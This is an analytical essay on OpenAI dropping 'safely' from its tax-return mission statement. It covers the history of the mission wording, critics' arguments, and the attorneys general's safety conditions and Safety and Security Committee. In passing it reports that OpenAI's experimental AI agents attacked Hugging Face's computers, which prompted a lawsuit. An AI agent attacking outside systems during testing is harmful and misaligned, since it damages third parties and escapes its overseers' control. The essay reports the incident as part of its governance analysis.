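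There is a good argument behind the joke. "Safely" described how OpenAI hoped its work would turn out, which a company can keep saying under any amount of commercial pressure, while the financial phrase dealt with the pressure itself. An organisation that owes nobody a return can delay or cancel a product without failing its investors, which makes its safety promises easier to believe. OpenAI made a similar connection in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, where it quoted its original goal, including the financial phrase, and said that a nonprofit structure had "seemed fitting".

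The phrase about profit was also much older than "safely", having appeared in eight returns rather than two. OpenAI still writes about safety elsewhere on the form, but in the return for 2023 it had already cut its other statement about profit, that its companies worked "unencumbered by profit incentives".

The phrase had probably stopped being true long before OpenAI deleted it, which weakens this argument. The for-profit arm had owed investors a share of its profits since 2019. The consumer group Public Citizen told the two attorneys general in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI's combined businesses had clearly been "functioning as a for-profit corporation" since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. If that is right, OpenAI filed at least one return with an outdated description of itself, and the 2024 edit made the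 form more accurate.

Critics can answer that by correcting the statement, OpenAI may also have admitted that it could no longer claim to be free of financial pressure. But this only shows that OpenAI needs to make money, which OpenAI says openly. Ebrahim's conclusion that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety needs further evidence. A company that needs profit might neglect safety to release products sooner, or it might spend heavily on safety because accidents drive customers away.

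### Ebrahim's comparisons and proposals

Ebrahim calls the restructuring a "test case" for how society oversees organisations that could "both provide enormous benefits and do catastrophic harm". He thinks society is failing the test because OpenAI's board has "apparently abandoned its mission of safety" and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have let it do so.

He offers three alternatives:

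| Case | What happened or what campaigners want | Contrast with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Health Net, a California health insurer | When it became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required that 80% of its equity go to a separate nonprofit health foundation | The OpenAI Foundation received 26% |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | The newspaper became a public benefit corporation in 2016 and belongs to a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute | Investors and employees own most of OpenAI |
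| A petition by California nonprofits | OpenAI would transfer all its assets to an independent nonprofit | The Foundation's directors mostly also run the company |

Health Net is the most useful comparison because a regulator in the same state secured a much larger share, 80%, for the nonprofit. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the 2025 deal, 80% of OpenAI would have been worth about $400 billion, instead of the $130 billion stake the nonprofit received. The cases differ in one important way, however, because Microsoft and other investors already had claims on OpenAI's profits. An attorney general who gave 80% of the shares to the nonprofit would have had to take much of that stake from those investors.

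A bigger stake for the foundation also seems unlikely to make OpenAI safer. A foundation with 80% of the company would lose more money than the present one if it held back a profitable product. Health Net's foundation was a better guardian presumably because it was a separate organisation. The Inquirer is a weaker comparison because a city newspaper does not need the hundreds of billions of dollars that Altman says OpenAI needs.

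The petition came from more than 50 organisations. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, they wanted Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to halt the conversion until OpenAI's charitable funds were "back in nonprofit hands". They put those funds at up to $300 billion. Bonta instead allowed a revised deal to go ahead.

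Ebrahim's alternatives concern ownership and independence, and they would make as much sense if OpenAI had never changed the wording. None would put "safely" back into the mission, so he seems to regard the deletion mainly as a symptom.

### Who took up the argument

The argument reached its widest audience in Fortune, ten days after Willison's post. Gioino's article there quoted Ebrahim at length and presented the deletion as a choice of profit over safety, though it also included OpenAI's statement that it had "rephrased" its mission to serve the same goal. Gioino wrote that investors are "now on the board", whereas Ebrahim had said only that the terms of the 2024 funding might let investors have board seats. Under the final deal, the Foundation appoints every director.

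In October 2026, a year after the restructuring, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades OpenAI on its promises to the attorneys general. They write that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission" and has since dismantled safety teams. The Report Card is almost certainly the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, including TechEquity, LatinoProsperity and Economic Security California. The campaigners refer to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own, and the words they quote from it nearly match a press release from the same month, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

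EyesOnOpenAI had criticised OpenAI for some time before it took up the deletion. In the May press release, it complained about conflicts of interest, the value of the nonprofit's assets and the independence of the board, and asked Bonta to order an independent valuation, but it did not mention the missing word. The Report Card cited Fortune's article as its source for the deletion, and Fortune had relied on Ebrahim. Several critics now make the same point, but their agreement adds little because they are mostly repeating Ebrahim's reading of a single form.

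The Report Card adds evidence about the company's incentives. By October the Foundation's board had grown to 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September, was the second director to serve only the Foundation, and OpenAI appointed him about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second. The campaigners also list business deals in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest. About two months after the restructuring agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. These facts support the suspicion that money influences decisions at OpenAI, but they don't show that anyone traded safety for money.

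Two coalition members, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), warned future shareholders in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation is legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price. In the Report Card, the coalition tells the public that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to do this, "even though the agreement and the law require it". The two claims are compatible, and together they make a more careful version of Ebrahim's charge, in which OpenAI's formal duties still favour the mission but the people in charge have strong reasons to neglect them.

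Not For Private Gain (2026) was more cautious in its September update. The campaign saw "early warning signs" that the Foundation was not overseeing the company as closely as the restructuring agreements intended, and thought the Foundation might lack the staff and access to do so. It also acknowledged that much of the relevant information is not public.

Politicians have mostly pursued other complaints. According to the Report Card, the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission about Altman's business dealings.

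Bonta, California's attorney general, has come closest to Ebrahim's view. On 15 November 2026, he announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that he was suing both the Foundation and the company after OpenAI's experimental AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Ebrahim said nearly the same in February, but Bonta bases his claim on how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. The lawsuit makes it harder to say that Bonta has simply let OpenAI abandon safety, although he is suing under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance and has left the restructuring in place.

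### Problems with the argument

The weakest step in the argument is inferring OpenAI's motive from the timing. The restructuring was under way for most of the year in which OpenAI could have changed the line, so almost any edit to that return would have coincided with it. The timing is therefore very weak evidence of why OpenAI removed "safely".

The earlier filings don't fit a simple story about money driving out safety either. OpenAI added "safely" to its mission line while Microsoft's investment was growing, which by Ebrahim's figures rose from $1 billion in 2019 to more than $13 billion by 2024. OpenAI may have wanted to reassure people while it was growing and dropped the word once it had its deal, but the returns contain no evidence of this, and a mundane explanation such as tidying up would fit them equally well.

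Ebrahim also overstates how much control the nonprofit lost. He confused shares with votes when he wrote that its board had "given up nearly three-quarters of its control", and Fortune probably got its similar figure from him. Aguilar and Bracy, also critics of OpenAI, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the board. Ebrahim himself lists the Foundation's power to appoint every director among the conditions that might help keep people safe, which is hard to reconcile with his figure.

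Ebrahim is fairer about OpenAI's public statements. He grants that the company still mentions safety when it discusses its mission, and quotes its website as saying that the mission requires advancing AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact" together. OpenAI (2026) continued to do this in its June 2026 public policy agenda, where it gave the same short mission and then put safety first among its policy priorities. Companies often say such things, so this is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves. But Ebrahim's evidence is also wording, and it would be odd to count the words OpenAI removed from a tax form while ignoring the ones it publishes elsewhere.

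Ebrahim's criticism of the attorneys general needs a similar qualification. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said his office had won concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized". Ebrahim objects, in the version The Week printed, that the memorandum doesn't indicate whether Bonta knew OpenAI had removed safety from its mission statement. Bonta could not have learned of the removal from the filed return, because Altman signed the return three weeks after the memorandum. He could have read the short mission in OpenAI's other documents, but those didn't show that anything had been deleted.

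Most of these objections don't refute Ebrahim's point that directors are harder to hold to a goal their mission leaves out, because it doesn't depend on motive. It would apply whether OpenAI cut "safely" on purpose or an employee pasted in a shorter sentence. But it assumes that the mission line has some effect on what directors must do, and that the old wording constrained them more than the new wording does.

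Earlier critics of OpenAI did not seem to object to the short wording. In April 2025, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general to stop the original restructuring plan (Goldman, 2025). They feared it would remove important safeguards and endanger OpenAI's founding mission, and they complained that the nonprofit would lose the power to enforce that mission. Goldman's Fortune article gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is almost exactly what OpenAI put on its tax form seven months later.

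## The view that the form caught up with an older mission

The experts who wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025 had little reason to find the short mission suspicious, because OpenAI had been using it for seven years. It appears in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, in nearly the same words as on the 2024 tax return. On this view, OpenAI replaced an outdated description on a tax form with the mission it already gave almost everywhere else, and adopted nothing new in 2024 or 2025.

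The documents support most of this view, but they don't show why OpenAI kept revising the old text for years instead of replacing it. OpenAI also had a second version of its mission that included the word "safe", but didn't use it on the form.

### Where the sentence came from

OpenAI originally worded its mission differently. Its founding announcement of 11 December 2015 gave the goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity (OpenAI, 2015), and its early tax returns opened with the same goal.

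That announcement has also lost a "safely". On its website, OpenAI now states its belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The sentence ends "as is possible safely" in the copy of the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same ending from OpenAI's website a day later, so OpenAI must have changed the text after publishing it. The date of the edit is unknown. The word limited how widely OpenAI wanted to spread its technology, and the current text has no such limit, though an editor might have cut the word only because "as is possible safely" is clumsy English.

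The certificate of incorporation that created the nonprofit originally did not mention the short mission or safety. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, includes the certificate, dated 8 December 2015. The stated purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". OpenAI would also try to make its technology open source "when applicable".

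OpenAI had the current wording of its mission by April 2018. Its Charter gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI (2018) used the same phrase in written testimony to Congress on 18 April. When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, it repeated the mission and added that it would pursue it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" and by sharing the benefits.

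OpenAI then added the sentence to its certificate. Not for Private Gain (2025), the campaign behind the experts' letter, dates the amended certificate to 23 April 2020 and quotes its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI put the same words on its tax form more than five years later.

In *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations did object to a change in OpenAI's certificate. They argued that, to benefit investors, OpenAI had dropped its open-source commitment after accepting donations under the old purpose. They acknowledged reasons to worry about open-source AI but thought profit was the real motive. Nobody could make the same complaint about safety, because the original purpose clause did not mention it.

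This history weakens the argument from timing. Ebrahim connects the short mission with a restructuring that lifted the cap on investors' returns, but OpenAI put that mission in its certificate in 2020, when the cap was still in place and the nonprofit still had full control of the business. If the wording is evidence that OpenAI ranks profit above safety, it should have been evidence of that in 2020 too.

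### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI gave its best-known explanation of the wording in a post on 27 December 2024 about its first restructuring plan. OpenAI wrote that "we rephrased our mission" to the AGI sentence, and that the "words and approach changed to serve the same goal". In Fortune, Gioino presented this passage as OpenAI's answer to the changes on its tax forms.

The passage is from an account of 2019 that begins "In 2019, we became more than a lab" and describes how OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. OpenAI quoted the safe-AGI clause from its March 2019 announcement in the same sentence, and the next paragraph starts with "That year". OpenAI published the post almost 11 months before Altman signed the 2024 return, so the passage cannot be a comment on it. The passage is still good evidence for the view that the mission was old, because OpenAI described the rewording as a past event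 before anyone had noticed a change on the form.

The post also suggests why OpenAI might prefer "ensure" to "build". OpenAI wrote that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective", which no single system would complete.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever commented on the deletion itself. Gioino quoted nothing from the company more recent than the 2024 post, and Willison quoted no comment at all. This doesn't show that OpenAI refused to explain, because it may have answered a question elsewhere.

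OpenAI has also given inconsistent accounts of when it adopted the mission. Its 2024 post dated the rephrasing to 2019, about a year too late. In April 2025, in its litigation with Musk, it told a federal court that it "has had one mission" since December 2015, a passage that Not for Private Gain quotes in a footnote. A month later, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that its founders had "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". It cited the Charter as evidence, but it published the Charter more than two years after its founding.

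The founders may well have had the idea from the start. In their announcement, they wrote about human-level AI and the need for an institution that would put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests. But they did not use the mission sentence, and the first certificate gave a different purpose. OpenAI had an obvious reason to stress continuity in 2025, since Musk and the petitioners were accusing it of abandoning its original mission.

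### The promises that came with it

The short mission is one sentence in the Charter, which is a page of commitments. In the next sentence, OpenAI said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself but would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. Under the heading "Long-term safety", it committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to persuading other developers to adopt the results.

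It also promised, as few companies would, that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2019 OpenAI said it was also willing to merge with such an organisation, even if its investors received less money or none.

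The promise leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or specify who would estimate a rival's chances, and OpenAI could decide that no competitor was careful enough to help. Even so, the promise shows that the short mission in 2018 meant making sure AGI goes well rather than building it first. OpenAI might achieve that goal by giving up its own attempt to build AGI and helping a rival.

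The experts who opposed the first restructuring plan relied on this difference. They argued in their letter that building AGI "is not its mission", and quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who made the same point in 2019. The short sentence suited their argument better than the one on the tax form, which until the 2024 return gave OpenAI's mission as building the technology. They also considered safety part of the mission, and elsewhere in the letter described OpenAI's purpose as "safely developing AGI for the benefit of humanity".

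OpenAI often did the same. The operating agreement of its for-profit arm gave the nonprofit's mission as "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity", as quoted in a May follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain (2025). Altman described the mission to the Senate in May 2023 as "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI wrote both of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity and of "developing safe AGI". Delaware's attorney general combined the two versions on the day the restructuring closed, describing the mission as being for AGI to benefit all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology" (Delaware News, 2025).

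OpenAI seems to have treated the two versions as interchangeable, which supports an innocent reading of the tax form. But they give outsiders different words to hold OpenAI to, and the version with "safe" fell out of use in more than one place in late 2025. When the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, the old operating agreement no longer governed it. OpenAI says the company and the Foundation now "have the same mission" and gives only the short sentence. Three weeks after the conversion, Altman signed the tax return without "safely". Coverage of the tax form missed the earlier change, which concerned the organisation that builds the AI.

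### The 2026 principles

OpenAI still uses the short sentence. It is the first line on the OpenAI Foundation's website, and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated it on 26 April 2026. The Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) wrongly called that document "a new mission statement". The mission in it is the same as in 2018, though the commitments around the mission have changed a great deal.

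| Topic | 2018 Charter | 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Building AGI | OpenAI will try to build it, but helping others to do so also fulfils the mission | The goal is to put "truly general AI" in as many people's hands as possible |
| A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing and start assisting | No equivalent |
| Unsolved safety problems | OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe | OpenAI expects periods when it must work with others to solve serious problems "before proceeding further" |
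| Concentration of power | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI will resist AI's potential to concentrate power |
| Conflicts of interest | The "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and OpenAI will minimise conflicts | No equivalent |
| Future changes | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI expects to update its positions and will explain when, how and why |

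Altman's five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety is not one of them, although it comes up under several. Under empowerment, he accepted a responsibility to minimise harm, including "local harms" as well as catastrophes, and to be cautious when the risks are uncertain. Under resilience, he wrote that OpenAI needs to "make safe systems" and to keep working on technical alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. But that principle is mostly about preparing the rest of society for dangerous AI, for example by developing defences that would work against any new pathogen.

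The passage about "before proceeding further" could matter more than the old promise. Unlike the Charter's promise, a pause that depends on whether problems have been solved would apply even if OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else. But Altman wrote only that he expects such periods and didn't say what would trigger one, whereas OpenAI wrote "we commit" in the Charter and specified a trigger.

Desmarais noticed that the promise to step aside is missing from the 2026 document. Altman didn't explain why, although in the same document he promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's principles. OpenAI still has the Charter on its website and has not said there that the new principles replace it, so it may regard the promise as still in force.

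Defenders of the tax form can fairly say that the short mission statement has always depended on other documents for its safety content. But that makes those documents more important, and in the newest of them OpenAI makes weaker promises than it did in 2018, so the mission's age is less reassuring.

### Why the tax returns used other words

If OpenAI had its present mission by 2018, it is odd that it kept reporting a different one to the IRS. It signed its 2018 return in November 2019, eight months after using the AGI sentence in announcing its for-profit arm. The returns for 2018 through 2023 all used the older text or revisions of it, and at least four of them came after OpenAI had put the AGI sentence in the certificate. The IRS asks for the mission an organisation has adopted, so if the AGI sentence was OpenAI's official mission, those returns were wrong and the 2024 return corrected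 the error.

Neglect could explain some of this, since the returns show other signs of careless copying. OpenAI's return for 2020 gave versions of both missions on the same page, so whoever prepared it may not have seen them as competing.

But OpenAI edited the mission line in four returns after it published the Charter, and in the last of those edits it inserted "safely". Whoever added that word to the first sentence had probably thought about what the mission was, and they kept the long version. The explanation that OpenAI forgot to update the form fits the years up to 2020 much better than the years after.

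A possible answer is that OpenAI matched the form to one description of its mission in 2023 and to another in 2025. The return for 2022 fell due in 2023, the year Altman told the Senate that the mission was safe and broadly beneficial AGI. The return's wording, "artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity", is close to this second version of the mission. Matching the form to different descriptions would explain both the addition and the removal of "safely" without any change in how much OpenAI cared about safety, but this is only a guess.

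The switch in 2025 has at least two mundane explanations. The restructuring required lawyers to write the mission into new documents, and they may have standardised the tax form at the same time. OpenAI was also telling a court that it had only ever had one mission, and it may have changed the form because eight tax returns with different wording weakened that claim. Either explanation would make the edit deliberate without implying that anyone wanted to drop safety.

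But OpenAI would have used the same 13 words if it had wanted to drop "safely". The mission on the 2024 form was at least seven years old when Altman signed it, but the record doesn't show who changed the form or whether anyone at OpenAI discussed losing the word. Internal drafts or emails could settle this, but searching OpenAI's public statements again probably won't.

### Comparison with other developers

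OpenAI has compared its mission with those of its competitors, but mainly to argue that its own is charitable and theirs are not. In its letter to Bonta, it contrasted itself with Meta, Google and Musk's company xAI, which it described as for-profit companies with no charitable commitment to AGI that benefits everyone. It acknowledged that xAI was a public benefit corporation registered in Nevada, but wrote that xAI "does not have a charitable mission". Its source was a company profile on Tracxn, a business database, which is weak evidence of a competitor's legal purpose.

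Anthropic is a closer match. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* discusses it together with OpenAI because both companies gave their boards unusual freedom to weigh other interests against profit. Willison looked at Anthropic's nearest equivalents to OpenAI's mission statements and found them "much less interesting".

These comparisons cover charitable status and board powers, so they don't show whether a mission that doesn't mention safety is unusual in the industry. Even if such missions are common, removing the word, as OpenAI did, is different from never having used it.

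## The view that binding safety duties now sit in other documents

On a third view, it hardly matters why OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement, which it may never explain. OpenAI's safety duties instead come from conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, attached to its restructuring. Both set out their position before Altman signed the 2024 tax return, so they were not responding to the missing word. But if they are right, OpenAI must put its mission ahead of profit in safety decisions, however it words the mission on its tax return.

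### The letter of September 2025

On 5 September 2025, while still reviewing the restructuring, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. The attorneys general called the deaths unacceptable and wrote that OpenAI had to deploy AI safely. They added that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

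They were treating safety as part of the mission, although the official text in the certificate of incorporation doesn't mention it. They may have had other wording in mind, because the latest tax return on file, for 2023, still had "safely" in its mission line. Presumably they thought AI can't benefit all of humanity if it contributes to the deaths of its users. Critics of the short mission fear that directors could read it more narrowly and accept serious harm to a few people because many others gain.

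Jennings went further when the restructuring closed. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) twice refers to a "public safety mission", and its summary of the mission adds safe development to the short mission statement. Her reading has some authority because Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. But a later attorney general could read the same statement more narrowly. Its interpretation would depend less on who holds the office if the certificate contained the word "safely".

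### The two sets of conditions

Bonta's conditions are in the 28-clause memorandum that his office signed with OpenAI on 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025). Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection a day later, after a review of just over a year. The table shows the main conditions that affect safety. Its Delaware paragraph numbers come from a comparison that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026.

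| Subject | California clause | Delaware paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | 3 | 2 | The company has the same mission as the Foundation |
| Charter | 4 | 3 | The company publishes the OpenAI Charter and uses its principles |
| Amendments | 7 | 5 | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission |
| Directors' decisions | 8 | 6 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission |
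| Committee's powers | 9, 11 | 7, 9 | The Safety and Security Committee has an approval right and can halt releases |
| Committee's chair | 10 | 8 | The chair does not sit on the company's board |
| Young people | 12 | 10 | OpenAI keeps taking steps to reduce risks to "teens and others" |
| Separate directors | 14 | 12 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board |
| Public reports | 17 | 15 | The company reports on its progress toward the mission at least once a year |
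| Notice | 19 | 17 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission |

The two sets of conditions mostly match. Only California's requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and to give notice before moving them, neither of which has much to do with safety. Jennings's statement covers teenagers and the annual reports, though her press release left out both.

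There may be a more interesting difference in the condition on separate directors. Under California's clause 14, "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice summarised its own condition as requiring two such directors in total, without mentioning "current" ones. OpenAI filled the second place in September 2026 with a new director, Paul Christiano. He clearly counts under Delaware's summary, but he wasn't a director in October 2025, so on a strict reading of clause 14 OpenAI still has to move one of the directors from that time off the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is usually critical of the company, accepts that his appointment met California's requirement.

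### Which mission the conditions protect

Clause 3 ties the Foundation's mission to the wording "currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation". The memorandum does not mention Form 990, so OpenAI could shorten the mission line on its tax return three weeks later without asking or telling Bonta. Ebrahim's complaint that Bonta may not have known about the deletion is also much weaker, because the mission Bonta protected already lacked "safely".

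Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings could have asked OpenAI to include safety in its mission, but they left the mission statement unchanged and put safety into separate conditions. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the public benefit in Anthropic's certificate, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. "Responsibly" is vague, but it is part of the company's legal purpose. The conditions on OpenAI are more specific than a single adverb would have been, though they cover fewer of the company's decisions.

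The company would need the Foundation's written approval under clause 7 to change its mission. At least 21 days before approving the change, the Foundation would have to send Bonta a notice with all the material facts. An incomplete notice would not count, and Bonta could hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. He could not veto it, so if he objected he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. No clause requires notice when the Foundation changes its own mission. But the two missions must be identical, so the company would have to change its mission too, and that change would require notice.

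The Charter, which includes safety promises and a commitment to help a careful rival, has less protection. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office, who described the Charter to the Financial Times as "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaign agrees that the Charter matters, but points out that the promise to help a rival isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate.

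OpenAI also may not need anyone's permission to edit the Charter. Clause 4 refers to the document "as published at" an address on OpenAI's website. Bonta could argue that this means the text online in October 2025, and he would probably have the better argument. But OpenAI has already removed a "safely" from its founding announcement after publishing it, so it would have been safer for the attorneys general to attach a copy of the Charter.

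### What directors may consider

Clause 8 is the most important condition for the third view. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ..." This rule is both a promise to two regulators and part of Article III of the company's certificate of incorporation, which the company cannot amend without the Foundation's approval.

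Suppose testers find that a new model is good at breaking into computer networks, and that fixing this would delay its release by three months and cost $2 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the loss to shareholders and consider only whether releasing the model now would serve the mission.

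Money could still affect the answer. A director might sincerely believe that losing $2 billion would delay research that helps humanity, or let a less careful competitor take the lead. Those would be arguments about the mission, so clause 8 doesn't clearly exclude them. Such arguments are easier to make when the mission leaves out "safely", so the mission's wording still matters despite the conditions.

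It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers, because the attorneys general didn't define "safety and security issues" in clause 8. They did specify that the phrase includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. The committee can therefore bring a question under the rule by taking it up, but a risk that nobody refers to the committee might never be treated as a safety issue. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is surely covered, but it's harder to say whether the rule applies to making ChatGPT more flattering or cutting the budget for monitoring. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

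### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and deploying models. Clause 9 also requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under clause 11, it can demand that the company reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model falls within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for delays twice.

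Clause 11 mentions halting releases but not halting training or internal tests. Models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The committee's general power to demand "mitigation measures" is probably broad enough to cover testing, and clause 9 refers to development as well as deployment. Still, the power to stop a training run is important enough that the attorneys general should have stated it explicitly.

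The public can't check exactly how far these powers go. The board defined them in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not released. The contract behind the approval right isn't public either, though Bonta is entitled to a copy. Clause 9 requires the right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and few people outside OpenAI know what that practice was. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the resolution. It was still asking in September 2026, when it also wanted OpenAI to disclose the relevant contract language and confirm that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing. It's hard to think of a good reason for withholding the definition of "safety and security", though OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping some contract terms confidential.

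Only the committee's chair has to be independent of the company's board. OpenAI had previously named four members on its website, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. If that membership hadn't changed, three of the four sat on both boards and could have outvoted Kolter, who did not. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the deal gives the committee a "pretty active role", but that its value would depend on who the members were and how close they were to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at the company, thought the committee needed more independence.

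Christiano's arrival addressed part of this concern, since he serves on the committee and not on the company's board. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. Two months later, Bonta's lawyers quoted Christiano's sentence about a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, attributing it only to current and former employees.

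Even independent members would have trouble supervising OpenAI on their own. Not For Private Gain called it "unrealistic" to expect part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees without help, and wanted the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. In September 2026, the campaign found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

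The attorneys general provided for this problem in clause 13, which requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this clause to get help, but outside experts would be better because anyone the company lent to it would be reviewing their own employer.

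Under Clause 10, Kolter also receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, plus anything else about safety that the board sees. This protects him from directors who might want to exclude him, but it doesn't help if executives fail to tell the board about a problem.

### The promises on teenagers and public reports

The clause on young people is surprisingly weak, given how the attorneys general wrote about the deaths. In clause 12, OpenAI agreed that it "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". Bonta and OpenAI did not specify any measures or set a standard for them, so almost any effort would comply. Bonta had said that his "top priority is, and always will be, protecting our kids" (quoted by Ebrahim, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). The clause will be of little help to families who want to argue that ChatGPT was unsafe.

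Clause 17 is more useful because the attorneys general used it to require public reports on OpenAI's "progress toward its mission", which Delaware law doesn't require of public benefit corporations. But the clause doesn't list topics the reports must cover. OpenAI could fill a report with scientific discoveries and user numbers and argue that these are how AGI benefits humanity. If the mission still included "safely", OpenAI would find it hard to publish such a report without a section on safety.

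Not For Private Gain has suggested eight topics for the reports, including when the committee delayed a model and why, how the committee learns of safety incidents, and what OpenAI has done to prepare for helping a rival under the Charter. Clause 17 does not oblige OpenAI to follow this list.

### The same people on both boards

Many of the conditions depend on the Foundation standing up to the company. Critics doubt that it will, because the two boards overlap. If the company asked to change its mission, most of the Foundation directors deciding whether to approve the change would also sit on the board that had requested it. Judith Bell, of the San Francisco Foundation, told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

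The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem with training. Under clause 21, directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps explain to directors when they should overrule the company. Someone who worked only for the Foundation would have been a better choice, though the arrangement isn't improper.

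Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was more optimistic, telling Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the outcome was better than he had expected. In his view, the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap because it gives the attorneys general a continuing way to intervene. That seems right, though an attorney general can challenge a bad decision only after learning of it, and a separate board could have stopped it earlier.

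Clause 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whether a director's outside interests matter. On the day the restructuring closed, OpenAI's website listed nine Foundation directors, including the economist Larry Summers, who is missing from the later version that lists eight. The company's board, which did not include Kolter, had eight members. Obsolete counted four who might not qualify: Altman, who is an employee, and three directors whose businesses buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its growth. On that count, the board was one independent director short of a majority. OpenAI uses a looser standard and counts everyone except Altman as independent.

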